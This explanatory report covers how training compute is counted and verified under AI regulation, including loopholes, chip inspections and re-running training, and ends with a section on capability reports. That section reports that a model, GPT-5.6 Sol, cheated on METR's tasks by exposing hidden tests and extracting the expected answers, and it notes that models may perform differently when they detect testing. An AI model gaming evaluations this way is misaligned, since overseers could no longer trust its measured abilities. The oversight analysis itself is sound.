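For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. If the developer goes through the data more than once, D includes the tokens from every pass.

A developer can also start from its chips. If N chips with a peak speed of H FLOP per second run for L seconds, then

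C = N × H × U × L

U is utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, says in its guide *Estimation* that large training runs typically achieve utilisation of 30 to 50 percent.

For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, the operation count is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Developers usually train a model further after the main phase, for example to make it follow instructions. Another 10^24 FLOP of such training would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^25, over the threshold.

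Suppose the developer ran the main training phase on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 28 days. At full speed the chips would have performed 2.42 × 10^25 operations. At 35 percent utilisation the count is 8.5 × 10^24, and at 45 percent it is 1.09 × 10^25. The count reaches the 10^25 line at about 41 percent. A developer that measures its utilisation has little choice about the result, but one that assumes a typical value can pick a number below 41 percent and defend it as normal.

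The operation count leaves some room too, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the smaller parameter count and 6.0 × 10^25 with the larger one, which is six times the EU threshold. Epoch AI counts only the active parameters, which is correct because the chips never perform the other operations. The developer is therefore entitled to the lower figure in this case.

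### What the Commission tells developers to count

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 tell developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and in particular anything that directly changes its parameters. They then go into detail on some activities:

| Activity | Does the compute count? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later training by the same developer | Yes |
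| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule covers it |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | No |
| Training other models that the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No, if only people learned from them |
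| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. But it can leave out the compute for generating data that it has published. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest counting the compute for any data the developer released shortly before it began work on the model, for example within six months. The guidelines don't require this. However, publishing the data would give it to competitors, so few developers are likely to do so just to lower their count.

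In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose the model writes ten answers of equal length and learns from one. Writing takes about 2 × P operations per token, so writing all ten takes 20 × P for each token of the answer it learns from. Learning from that answer takes another 6 × P per token. The total is 26 × P, more than four times what the standard formula gives if D includes only the tokens the model learned from. The general rule seems to cover all 26 × P, but a developer could argue that only the last 6 × P changed the parameters.

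Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer might train a "teacher" model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then train a smaller "student" on the teacher's answers with 5 × 10^24. The student's count includes the compute the teacher used to write private answers, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The student can therefore stay below the threshold while gaining much of the teacher's ability. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole, and they supported the Commission's draft, which counted the teacher's training compute. The final guidelines exclude it. One argument for the exclusion is that a teacher can have many students, and its training compute would otherwise count in full for each one.

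The developer may have separate duties for the teacher model if it places that model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing a model on the market can include using it only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others. It is not obvious whether training a student model qualifies.

The compute used in a failed run counts if the developer starts the next run from the abandoned model's parameters, but not if all it keeps is what its engineers learned. Only the developer knows which of these happened.

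Even a correct deduction can move a model below the threshold. Chips have limited memory, so developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. If they repeat the whole prediction step, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. A chip-based count of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP then includes 3 × 10^24 of repeated work. The developer may subtract it and report 9 × 10^24, but the Commission could not check the deduction without knowing how the training software ran. Casper and colleagues would count the repeated work, because they think such exclusions make the count easier to game.

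The guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the EU threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company may therefore gain by overestimating the original compute, since a higher estimate raises the limit.

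### How wrong an estimate may be

The Commission measures its 30 percent margin against the figure the developer reports, and relies on the developer's best judgement. A developer that reports 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP could have used almost 1.29 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. One that reports 0.86 × 10^25 when the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25 is outside it, because the difference is 40 percent of the reported figure.

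The margin allows for honest uncertainty but does not raise the threshold. A developer whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 cannot report 0.9 × 10^25 on the grounds that the two are close. A developer whose best estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross it.

The guidelines expect developers to write down their method and assumptions. But only a developer that notifies the Commission has to send it a figure, to two significant digits, with a description of the method. A developer that estimates its training compute at 9.6 × 10^24 doesn't have to share its calculation until the Commission asks. Casper and colleagues want an itemised report instead, with a calculation for each activity and a justification for everything left out. They accept that this would add work for developers and create a security risk, since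 the reports would contain sensitive details.

### Who wants a low figure and who wants a high one

Open-source developers close to the threshold have an extra reason to want a low figure, because the EU exempts them from some documentation duties only while their models stay out of the systemic-risk class.

Governments also have an interest in where the threshold is set. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

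A developer can also stay below the threshold by training less and letting the model compute for longer on each answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) finds that the AI Act does not appear to count this computation, and recommends counting the part that exceeds an efficient level. This approach is expensive because the developer pays for the extra compute with every answer instead of once, during training.

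Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of models, which would avoid much of this. A law could apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or compute in a year. The total could include teacher models, failed runs and experiments, so a company would gain nothing by lowering one model's count. Companies would probably argue about what counts as AI research instead, but invoices would at least record their spending. Casper and colleagues similarly note that a company buying services from another developer may not know how much compute those services used but can show what it paid.

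A high compute figure can help a company impress investors, customers and recruits. A start-up that wants to look like a leading developer can exaggerate without lying. The company in the example could advertise that its chips can perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 28 days, which is true even if they achieved only 35 percent of that. Other companies sell themselves as efficient, and for them a low figure pleases both customers and regulators.

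### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours. The company used H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. With the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek described, the training would take about 57 days. It would cost $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour, a rent that heise online's *DeepSeek* explains was hypothetical.

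DeepSeek stated that its cost figure for V3 covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it for the whole cost of developing the model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* attributes the mistake mainly to the public reaction, because DeepSeek had disclosed what the figure left out.

The most prominent rebuttal came from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, whose *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) compared the "$6M" headline to taking one item on a parts list for the price of the whole product. It estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total, with another $944 million to operate them. But DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and both companies used them for trading, research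 and serving customers as well as training. The $1.6 billion therefore includes much that wasn't spent on V3, although the $5.6 million leaves out some of what was.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours look plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's size, close to the reported 2.8 million. This only tests whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, because the model size and the amount of data also came from the company.

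*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, and contrasts them with the 30.84 million chip-hours that Llama 3.1 405B needed, which is 11 times as many. But training the Llama model also took more than 11 times as many operations, mainly because it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so DeepSeek's numbers don't require implausibly fast chips.

Casper and colleagues object instead that the $5.6 million excludes the training of R1, another DeepSeek model, whose outputs V3 partly learned from. This is a fair criticism if the figure is taken to measure the whole project. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so adding all of the compute behind R1 would count V3's main training run twice.

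DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek left it out on purpose, because the figure would have shown that the company had more chips than its public story suggested. They offer no direct evidence of this motive, though a company under export controls has reasons to be discreet about its chips.

DeepSeek stated what its V3 figure covered, so the figure was not a misreport. Its silence on R1 was an omission, but the EU's reporting duties had not yet begun. The Commission's later guidelines count compute in much the same way as DeepSeek did, also leaving out exploratory research and the training of a teacher model, but they would add the compute used to generate private synthetic data. V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so this extra compute would have to be about twice that to bring the total to the EU threshold.

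### What outsiders can estimate

When a developer publishes no compute figure, Epoch AI tries to estimate one. It prefers to count operations, because a chip-based estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation. For ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days, Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilisation and a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The result was 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

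If the developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. The estimate is too high when a developer is unusually efficient. V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, so a curve based on models like Llama would overstate V3's compute about tenfold. A student model that learned from a strong teacher could cause the same error. Epoch AI reduces the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency, but it first has to judge how efficient the new model is.

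Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three confidence levels, each with a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The range is a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. A confident estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of 4 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25. The whole range lies above the EU threshold only if a confident estimate exceeds 3 × 10^25 or a speculative one exceeds 3.1 × 10^26. Epoch AI rates its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative because it had to rely on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the run.

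Epoch AI also records the compute for later fine-tuning separately, while the Commission adds it to the main run under the EU's legal definition. In the example at the start of this section, Epoch AI's main entry could be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the legal count is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

Outside estimates cover only some of the models that matter to regulators. Epoch AI warns that its projections of how many models will exceed a threshold are probably bigger undercounts the further the threshold is below the largest training runs. Models that use less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for notable models, and their developers are less likely to document them publicly. Many of the models that were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026 probably have these gaps, so outside estimates are scarcest near the threshold, where a small error in the count can change whether the duties apply.

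## Ways to check a developer's compute report

Outside estimates rarely settle whether a model is just above or just below a threshold, so a regulator needs evidence from the developer, its suppliers or its chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that compute rules in the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none of the three had set up an independent technical way to verify them.

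The possible evidence ranges from electricity bills to the model itself:

| What the checker receives | What it can establish | Readiness | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases, electricity use, infrared images | The most compute a site could have supplied | Usable now, but rough | Size of the data centres |
| Cloud companies' billing records | The most compute a customer could have used there | Usable now | Spending and timing |
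| Training logs and accounts | How the developer arrived at its figure | Usable now | Methods, plans and costs |
| Signed counts from chips | How many operations each chip performed | Years away | Little, if well designed |
| A full record of training, for partial re-running | Whether the recorded training took place | Prototypes on small models | Data and model, unless both sides use a trusted cluster |

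### Chips, electricity and buildings

The least intrusive checks use records that exist for other reasons. Chip makers know how many chips they sold to each customer, and power companies meter data centres. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example could have performed at most 2.42 × 10^25 operations in 28 days. A company with 4,000 such chips could not have reached the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time even at peak speed, so a regulator could skip further checks on it.

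If a developer has enough chips to pass the threshold, purchase records can only make a low report look suspicious. Suppose the developer with 10,000 chips reported 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That would mean its chips achieved 10 percent of their peak speed, far below the usual range, and the regulator could ask why. But the regulator would have no reason to question a figure just under the threshold.

Electricity use can show whether the chips were busy. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a cluster of 10,000 chips uses 360,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is 100 times the daily use Ansari reports for training BLOOM, an older open language model. An inspector would be very unlikely to miss a load that large, and infrared imaging can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre.

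But a climate simulation on the same chips can also use a lot of power. Heim and colleagues add that power use doesn't rise in proportion to the work a chip does. So a meter probably couldn't distinguish 35 percent utilisation from 45 percent, a difference that decides whether the model in the example is above the threshold.

### Records held by cloud companies

A cloud company knows which chips a customer rented and for how long, and the customer can hardly alter the bill. Heim and colleagues call estimating a customer's compute from such data "compute accounting". The total is an upper limit for any single training run, because the customer may have divided its chips among several jobs. Cloud companies can lower this limit by measuring how busy the chips were. Six cloud companies said in interviews that they often collect such measurements already, to improve their services.

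Cloud companies' records are useful for checking a developer's report because the developer doesn't write them, just as an employee doesn't write the employer's report to the tax authority. They are less useful if the developer rents from several companies, since each sees only part of its work. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total amount. Somebody would still have to combine the figures and establish that the customers are the same firm. Names, addresses and payment details are fairly easy to fake, so Heim and colleagues suggest closer checks, like those banks make on risky clients.

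Cloud records are least useful when the developer owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules should also cover companies that supply their own computing power. This would create records where there might otherwise be none, but the same company would write both the report and the records used to check it. A cloud company in a close partnership with a developer may not be fully independent either.

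The regulator also has to know what the rented chips were doing. Researchers have trained software to recognise different kinds of AI work from how busy the chips are, with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would be as accurate in commercial data centres, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even 95 percent may be too low. If a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs and only 10 are training runs that a developer must report, a 5 percent error rate produces about 50 false alarms. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are using the chips for, comparing the declaration with the software's result and investigating the doubtful cases.

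### Logs and accounts

An inspector who visits the developer can read its training logs, job schedules, invoices and code. The Commission can already demand such information under Article 91. Detailed records are the natural way to settle disputed deductions, such as those for repeated calculations or failed runs. An inspector who reads them also learns how the developer builds its models.

The developer's own software writes the logs, so it could record false numbers. The developer can make the logs hard to change afterwards by using hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes whenever the file changes. If the developer sends the regulator a hash of its log every day, it cannot secretly rewrite an old entry, but that entry could have been false when it was logged. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, similarly says that hashes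 can prove that a record has not changed but not that the claimed training produced it.

Statistical analysis of the logs doesn't solve this problem. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2,700 training runs of very small models, some honest and some with simulated cheating. The analysis detected strong tampering that affected every step of training, but it could not distinguish honest runs from invented ones that reused statistics from real training.

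An inspector can make compute logs harder to fake by comparing them with evidence from outside the developer. A false log has to match the electricity meter readings, the chip invoices and the developer's model release dates. Keeping them consistent probably requires help from several employees, any of whom could report the developer.

### Signed measurements from the chips

A chip could count its own operations and sign the total with a secret key built into its hardware. The regulator could then confirm that the total came from that chip without seeing the model or the data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this among several ways to make a developer's claims verifiable.

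Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters that track operations. Ansari considers them weak protection against cheating, because Nvidia designed them to find faults and the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) can access them. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. They would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, so space on the chip is not the main obstacle.

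The harder problem is that the owner has the chip and can try to tamper with it indefinitely. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering as an open problem, along with protecting trade secrets and supporting many kinds of chips and networks. They also want more work on the cost and how long the rollout would take. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If chip makers had started in April 2026, signed counts would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

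Even a perfect counter would include work that EU law allows the developer to leave out of the reported number, such as safety tests and answers to customers. The regulator would still need the logs to divide the signed total by type of work.

### Telling training from other work

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether a regulator could use physical measurements to tell what a chip is doing. When Ansari wrote in April, no published study had measured how often methods based on power readings misclassify other work as training, and nobody had systematically tested such methods against operators who disguise their work.

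Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They did this once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and mistook 3.06 percent of other work for training. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chips.

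When Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training in ways the software had not seen before, its accuracy averaged 92 percent but fell to 43 percent in the hardest case. In a large data centre where 10,000 chips are all answering customers' questions, one round of checks could also raise about 300 false alarms. The regulator can make the software more cautious about flagging chips, but it will then miss more real training.

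All of this assumes genuine readings, but an operator that controls the software could report false ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cables. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished between training, running finished models, and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

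Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. Software that had not seen the disguise before caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. An additional rule raised this to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the software would catch new ones. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A disguised run would therefore take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long and use more chip time, which the developer would also have to hide.

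Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, while a large training run uses tens of thousands. A regulator would need access to the data centre to install its probes, and probably a permanent presence to protect them. The probe also shows only that a chip is training a model, without identifying the model or measuring the total compute.

### Re-running parts of the training

A regulator could in principle check a training run by repeating all of it, but this would cost as much as the original. The repeat also wouldn't match the original exactly, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order and each addition involves rounding. These small differences grow over a long run.

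A checker can test a compute report by repeating parts of the training. The developer saves complete copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records the training settings and the order of the data. The checker picks some checkpoints at random, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the result with the developer's copy. Differences between the original and repeated training stay small enough over these short stretches for the comparison to work.

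If a share s of the stretches is fabricated and the checker tests k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If a tenth of the stretches of a training run are fabricated, 22 tests give a 90 percent chance of catching the developer. If only one in a hundred is fabricated, the same chance takes 230 tests. These numbers don't depend on the length of the run, so checking a very large model requires no more tests than checking a small one, though each test takes more compute. The developer must not know in advance which stretches the checker will pick.

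*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets two conditions for accepting a record. Running the declared work must produce the claimed result, and producing the record any other way must be infeasible. Re-running the work tests the first condition. The second is harder to guarantee, and Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which false records passed an earlier version of the test and took less work to produce than honest training.

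The checker also has to decide how large a difference to accept between its results and the developer's. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes re-running parts of the training on other machines, notes that an honest developer and an honest checker can get slightly different results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reduces the difference by calculating more precisely and recording how the developer's chips rounded their results, but this slows training and takes up storage. The method also did not yet work for training spread over many machines, which is how developers train their largest models.

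Prototypes now need less computation, but they remain far from the scale of leading models. Nguyen and colleagues combined re-running with their statistical test and wrongly rejected 0 to 4.4 percent of honest runs, depending on the type of model. Their whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training, mostly because the checker first trained a comparison model. The re-running took less than 1.5 seconds per submission and accounted for most of the accuracy on the kinds of cheating they tested. Their largest models had about 500,000 parameters, while Llama 3 405B has roughly 800,000 times as many.

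*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software tested on models with up to 2 billion parameters. The software adds an entry to a signed record every time training adjusts the model, and re-runs about 1 percent of these updates as training proceeds. On two chips, it slowed training by at most 19 percent and increased memory use by at most 11 percent. If a developer falsified 300 updates, the software would have about a 95 percent chance of re-running at least one of them.

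The record is particularly useful for checking compute because each entry contains a fingerprint of the model before and after the update. If the developer leaves out part of the training, the fingerprints no longer match. The checker also has to know the model's starting point, since otherwise the developer could begin recording partway through training.

Liu and Sharma's system runs on the developer's own computers. They make what they call an engineering assumption that the developer cannot forge or alter the program that signs the record. A leading AI developer has engineers who could make a serious attempt to do so. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, would require less trust. But one system that Liu and Sharma cite takes almost a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in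 proportion to model size, one update of Llama 3 405B would take about 11 hours.

### Inspecting a random sample of chips

Re-running can confirm a record but cannot reveal a training run for which the developer submitted none. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme that starts from the chips instead:

1. Governments track every advanced AI chip from the factory to its owner and keep a directory. This is easier than it sounds because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips.
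2. At random moments, each chip's firmware briefly pauses it and copies the piece of the model in its memory. The developer keeps the copy, while the chip or a trusted server stores its hash.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript, so that it cannot change the transcript later.
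4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For every hash they find, the developer has to produce a transcript of training that would have led to that piece of the model. The inspectors and the developer test the transcript in a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

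The inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because a large training run uses many chips and one is enough to expose it. Let q be the share of the developer's chips that would provide evidence of the run. To find at least one with probability p, the inspectors need N inspections over the length of the run, where

N ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

and

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × m))

Here H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of operations a chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the developer owns. Each chip saves f copies a day on average, and m days pass between rounds of inspection.

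A developer with 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 would need at least 314 of them, or 0.314 percent, to spread a secret run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP over a year. If each of those chips saves a copy every ten days on average, 95 percent of them will have saved at least one in any 30-day period, so the chance q that a single inspection catches the developer is about 0.298 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of catching the developer, inspectors would need to make 771 inspections a year, or about 63 every 30 days. Shortening the run would not help the developer much, because it would have to use more chips at once.

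Larger runs take fewer inspections to detect. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the same developer would face only 60 inspections a year. Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to detect runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The total was about 232,000 a year, which would require 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

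Shavit guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. A copy saved before a run reaches the limit doesn't show a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. Inspectors can close this gap by planning their inspections as if the limit were half as large, but they then need about twice as many inspections.

Several parts of the scheme don't exist yet. Many older chips lack the security features it needs, and Shavit would exempt some newer ones because their firmware cannot reliably distinguish training from scientific computing. Inspectors could therefore vouch only for monitored chips. Shavit acknowledges that nobody has a provably secure way to test a transcript. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates saving copies of the model on the chip as moderately feasible and one to five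 years away.

### Training that nobody declared

When a developer declares a training run, the regulator can ask for its logs, rerun parts of the training and compare the result with electricity meter readings. To rule out a second, undeclared run, the regulator has to account for nearly everything else the developer's chips did.

Suppose a developer owns 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, the chips could perform 1.58 × 10^27 operations in a year. The developer documents 97 percent of its chip time and says the rest went on repairs, idle time and small experiments. At 40 percent utilisation, the undocumented 3 percent would be enough for a run of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU threshold.

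To rule out a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would have to account for all but 1.6 percent of the chip time. Ordinary repairs and idle time could easily exceed that. For California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the regulator could leave almost 16 percent unexplained. For a developer with ten times as many chips, these figures would be 0.16 and 1.6 percent, so a fixed threshold becomes harder to enforce as developers grow.

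Unexplained chip time doesn't prove a violation, since honest developers have gaps in their records too. A law could require developers to account for their chip time, so that regulators could punish a missing record without proving a secret training run. Shavit makes a similar point about financial audits, in which refusing to cooperate itself suggests guilt.

Accounting for chip time also makes declared runs easier to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that this accounting limits the computing power available for producing false records. But the method works only if the regulator knows about all the developer's chips. A developer might keep chips in another country or rent them through another company, and accounts for its known data centres would not show those chips.

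*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another safeguard, a device that records all traffic in and out of a data centre. The device could make it harder to move a secretly trained model out unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the training. This works only if the device covers every connection to the outside and somebody makes sure the operator has no hidden means of communication.

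### Privacy, security and state control

Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data without permission unless the law or system maintenance requires it. Heim and colleagues want to keep this protection. They would use records of hardware and timing, and only for the few customers that rent enough chips to train a leading model. These records are still sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them when a rival has started a large training run.

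A regulator's power probe could also reveal the design and parameters of a developer's AI models. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have recovered both from chips' physical signals. Their results suggest that a regulator could reduce this risk by using a slower probe, which would presumably reveal less. They measured the current ten million times a second, but their software did nearly as well with 256 times fewer measurements.

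Firmware that can pause a chip and copy its memory would be valuable to a spy. Shavit proposes leaving the copies with the developer, giving inspectors only the hashes and doing the re-running in the isolated cluster. Both sides then have to trust that cluster, which Shavit expects to be difficult to maintain. A chip maker could also build in a secret way to switch off the logging. Publishing the design of the security components would let outsiders look for such a switch, but they would still have to confirm that the factory followed the design.

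Developers are also less willing to accept checks that slow training or take up storage. Shavit expects far less resistance to an extra cost of 1 percent than to one of 20 percent, and Liu and Sharma's prototype is close to the higher figure. An extra cost of 19 percent would add $19 million to a training run that uses $100 million of chip time.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware controls could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Some of the mechanisms they discuss go beyond reporting, such as chips that stop working without a valid licence. They say regulators can reduce these risks by limiting the controls to AI chips for data centres, which made up less than 0.00025 percent of chips produced in 2023. Shavit also excludes personal computers and considers policing them unacceptable.

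These limits protect ordinary computer owners, but not an AI company in a dispute with its government. Separating measurement from control would help, because a government cannot use a chip's signed count to shut the chip down. The company would still have to trust that a later firmware update won't make a shutdown possible.

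## Reports on what AI models can do

A regulator could use a verified compute count to check how much training a model had, but not whether the model can break into a bank's computers or help someone make a pathogen. To judge those abilities, regulators rely on capability reports, which developers base largely on their own tests. California, for example, makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments but lets them choose the tests.

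### How a developer arrives at a result

A developer might measure a model's hacking skill with short puzzles, or with a simulated company network that would take an expert a day to break into. A model can do well on the puzzles and badly on the network. The developer chooses which test to use, and it also decides, in its own safety framework, which results count as dangerous.

A developer testing its own model decides how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance. Testers can reword the instructions, give the model software tools or let it make several attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. The developer could truthfully give a regulator the first figure and its customers the second. If the task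 is hacking, the 89 percent figure matters more when the hacker can keep trying, but the 20 percent figure matters more when the first failure would set off an alarm.

Testers also need time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 and expected that more work to draw out the models' abilities would have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A score may therefore be low only because the testers stopped early. If the developer's engineers know that another week of work would raise the score, the developer is misreporting if it presents the score as the model's limit, even though the score is accurate. A model may also perform differently when it detects a test.

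Finally, the developer decides what to publish. In the Future of Life Institute's safety survey of AI companies (2025), OpenAI said that outside groups, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had tested early and final versions of o3. OpenAI said it reports the groups' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

### One model, three scores

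In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its standard set of software tasks. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR summarizes the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often. It slipped code into its early submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's score depends on what METR does with those attempts:

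| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the tester treats cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent. Discarding attempts also leaves less data. METR had none left for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of its middle estimate, which discards cheating attempts, is more than five years of full-time work.

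The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Erben and colleagues compared two methods of counting training compute, and the results differed by a factor of only 1.4 on average. A law that imposed duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule, but would under either of the other two.

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its skill. Counting it as success credits the model with engineering it didn't do, although a regulator would want to know that a model can break out of its test. METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. A developer could choose the favourable definition, publish only the 11.3-hour figure, and defend it as the standard method.

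METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could change the result before scoring starts.

### Strong for customers, harmless for regulators

Developers have an incentive to overstate their models' abilities to customers and investors, but also to understate dangerous capabilities, which can bring extra duties and delay a release. These opposing incentives often fail to keep a developer's reports accurate because they affect different capabilities, with customers asking about writing software and regulators asking about pathogens. The incentives conflict most directly in cybersecurity, where a model that can find flaws for a customer to fix can also find them for an attacker.

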